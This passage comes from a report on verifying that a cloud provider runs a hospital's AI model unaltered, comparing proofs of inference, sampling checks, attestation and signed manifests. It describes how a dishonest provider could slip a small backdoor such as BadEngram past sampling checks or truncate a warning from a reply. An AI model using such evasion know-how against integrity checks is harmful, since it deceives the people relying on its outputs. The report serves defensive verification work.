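| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | 24 × 1,024 | About 221 s | One H100 GPU |

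Proving still adds a large overhead to running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 letters of that length would cost the hospital $640. For $6.40, the hospital could instead wait until the provider had sent all 10,000 letters, then ask for proofs of 100 chosen at random. If the provider had altered 1% of the letters, this would expose it 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The provider couldn't fix the altered letters afterwards, because the hospital would already have them.

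Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one, but it still takes some time and storage. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 135 mebibytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request.

### What the proofs leave out

The proof covers a slightly different model from the one that providers normally run. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, but GPUs use rounded, floating-point numbers, so Sable and FlashProve first convert the model to an integer version, which changes some answers. The most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the 16-bit model's at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve's version, the figure was 6.8% on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

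Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models still scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics. But the hospital would have to test and approve the integer version as a separate model, and the provider would have to serve that version. If the provider kept serving the original, it would sometimes be unable to produce a proof for a reply it had computed honestly.

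The proof may also cover less than the whole reply. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser rule than requiring the most likely token. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. If a letter ended with a warning not to take two drugs together, a provider could remove the warning and the rest would still pass. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the reply ends.

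The owner must also trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team and its academic partners proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a proof-checking language, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the model's calculation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The client checks these values in about 12 milliseconds, but doesn't directly check the calculations off that path.

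FlashProve-Next, a separate project from FlashProve despite its name, checks a random sample of the steps in ordinary floating-point inference, so the provider doesn't need an integer version. The provider commits to a record of the calculation, and the hash of that commitment determines which steps it must prove. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

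This works well against a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, because nearly every step is then wrong, but it is poorly suited to catching subtle sabotage. Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is bad, and the design explicitly excludes small changes to the output. The BadEngram backdoor changed part of one layer out of 48. A sample might hit that layer, but the provider could discard the failed attempt and try again. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth would still not guarantee detection of a change this small, and it would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work by a factor of 6.6.

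Cloud providers don't yet routinely offer proofs of inference. Sable and FlashProve are open source, so a willing provider could try them, but Anthropic's system is a prototype. The hospital can't get a proof unless its provider offers one.

### Cryptographic weaknesses and legal duties

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly reported cryptographic weaknesses without naming the algorithms. Signatures, attestation and proofs all depend on cryptography, so the weaknesses could affect them. If they affect a signature scheme that owners or chip makers use, an attacker might be able to forge manifests or attestation statements. Sable's proofs rely on a hash function instead of signatures and would fail only if that function were weak. Until more is known, owners should use signing tools that let them change the algorithm and sign their models again. The OpenSSF format already supports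 several kinds of keys and certificates.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers of the most advanced models to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A hospital that adapts somebody else's model is not such a developer, so it will probably have to get similar protection through its contract with the cloud provider.

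### Which changes each mechanism can catch

The table assumes that the owner signs the model before upload, the attested software checks the manifest, and the provider proves the full computation behind every reply.

| Mechanism | In transit | In storage | In GPU memory | In the serving code | By a dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Yes | Yes, until the check | No | Only in files on the list | No, because it can skip the check |
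| Attested hardware | Yes | Yes | Blocks most outside access, but misses later bit flips | Yes, if the approved version is sound | Yes, unless it breaks the hardware's protection |
| Proof of inference | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reply changes | Yes, if the reply changes | Yes |
| Output checks | If the test answers change | If the test answers change | If the test answers change before a reload | Only if the test prompts trigger the change | Only if it can't recognise the tests and the answers change |
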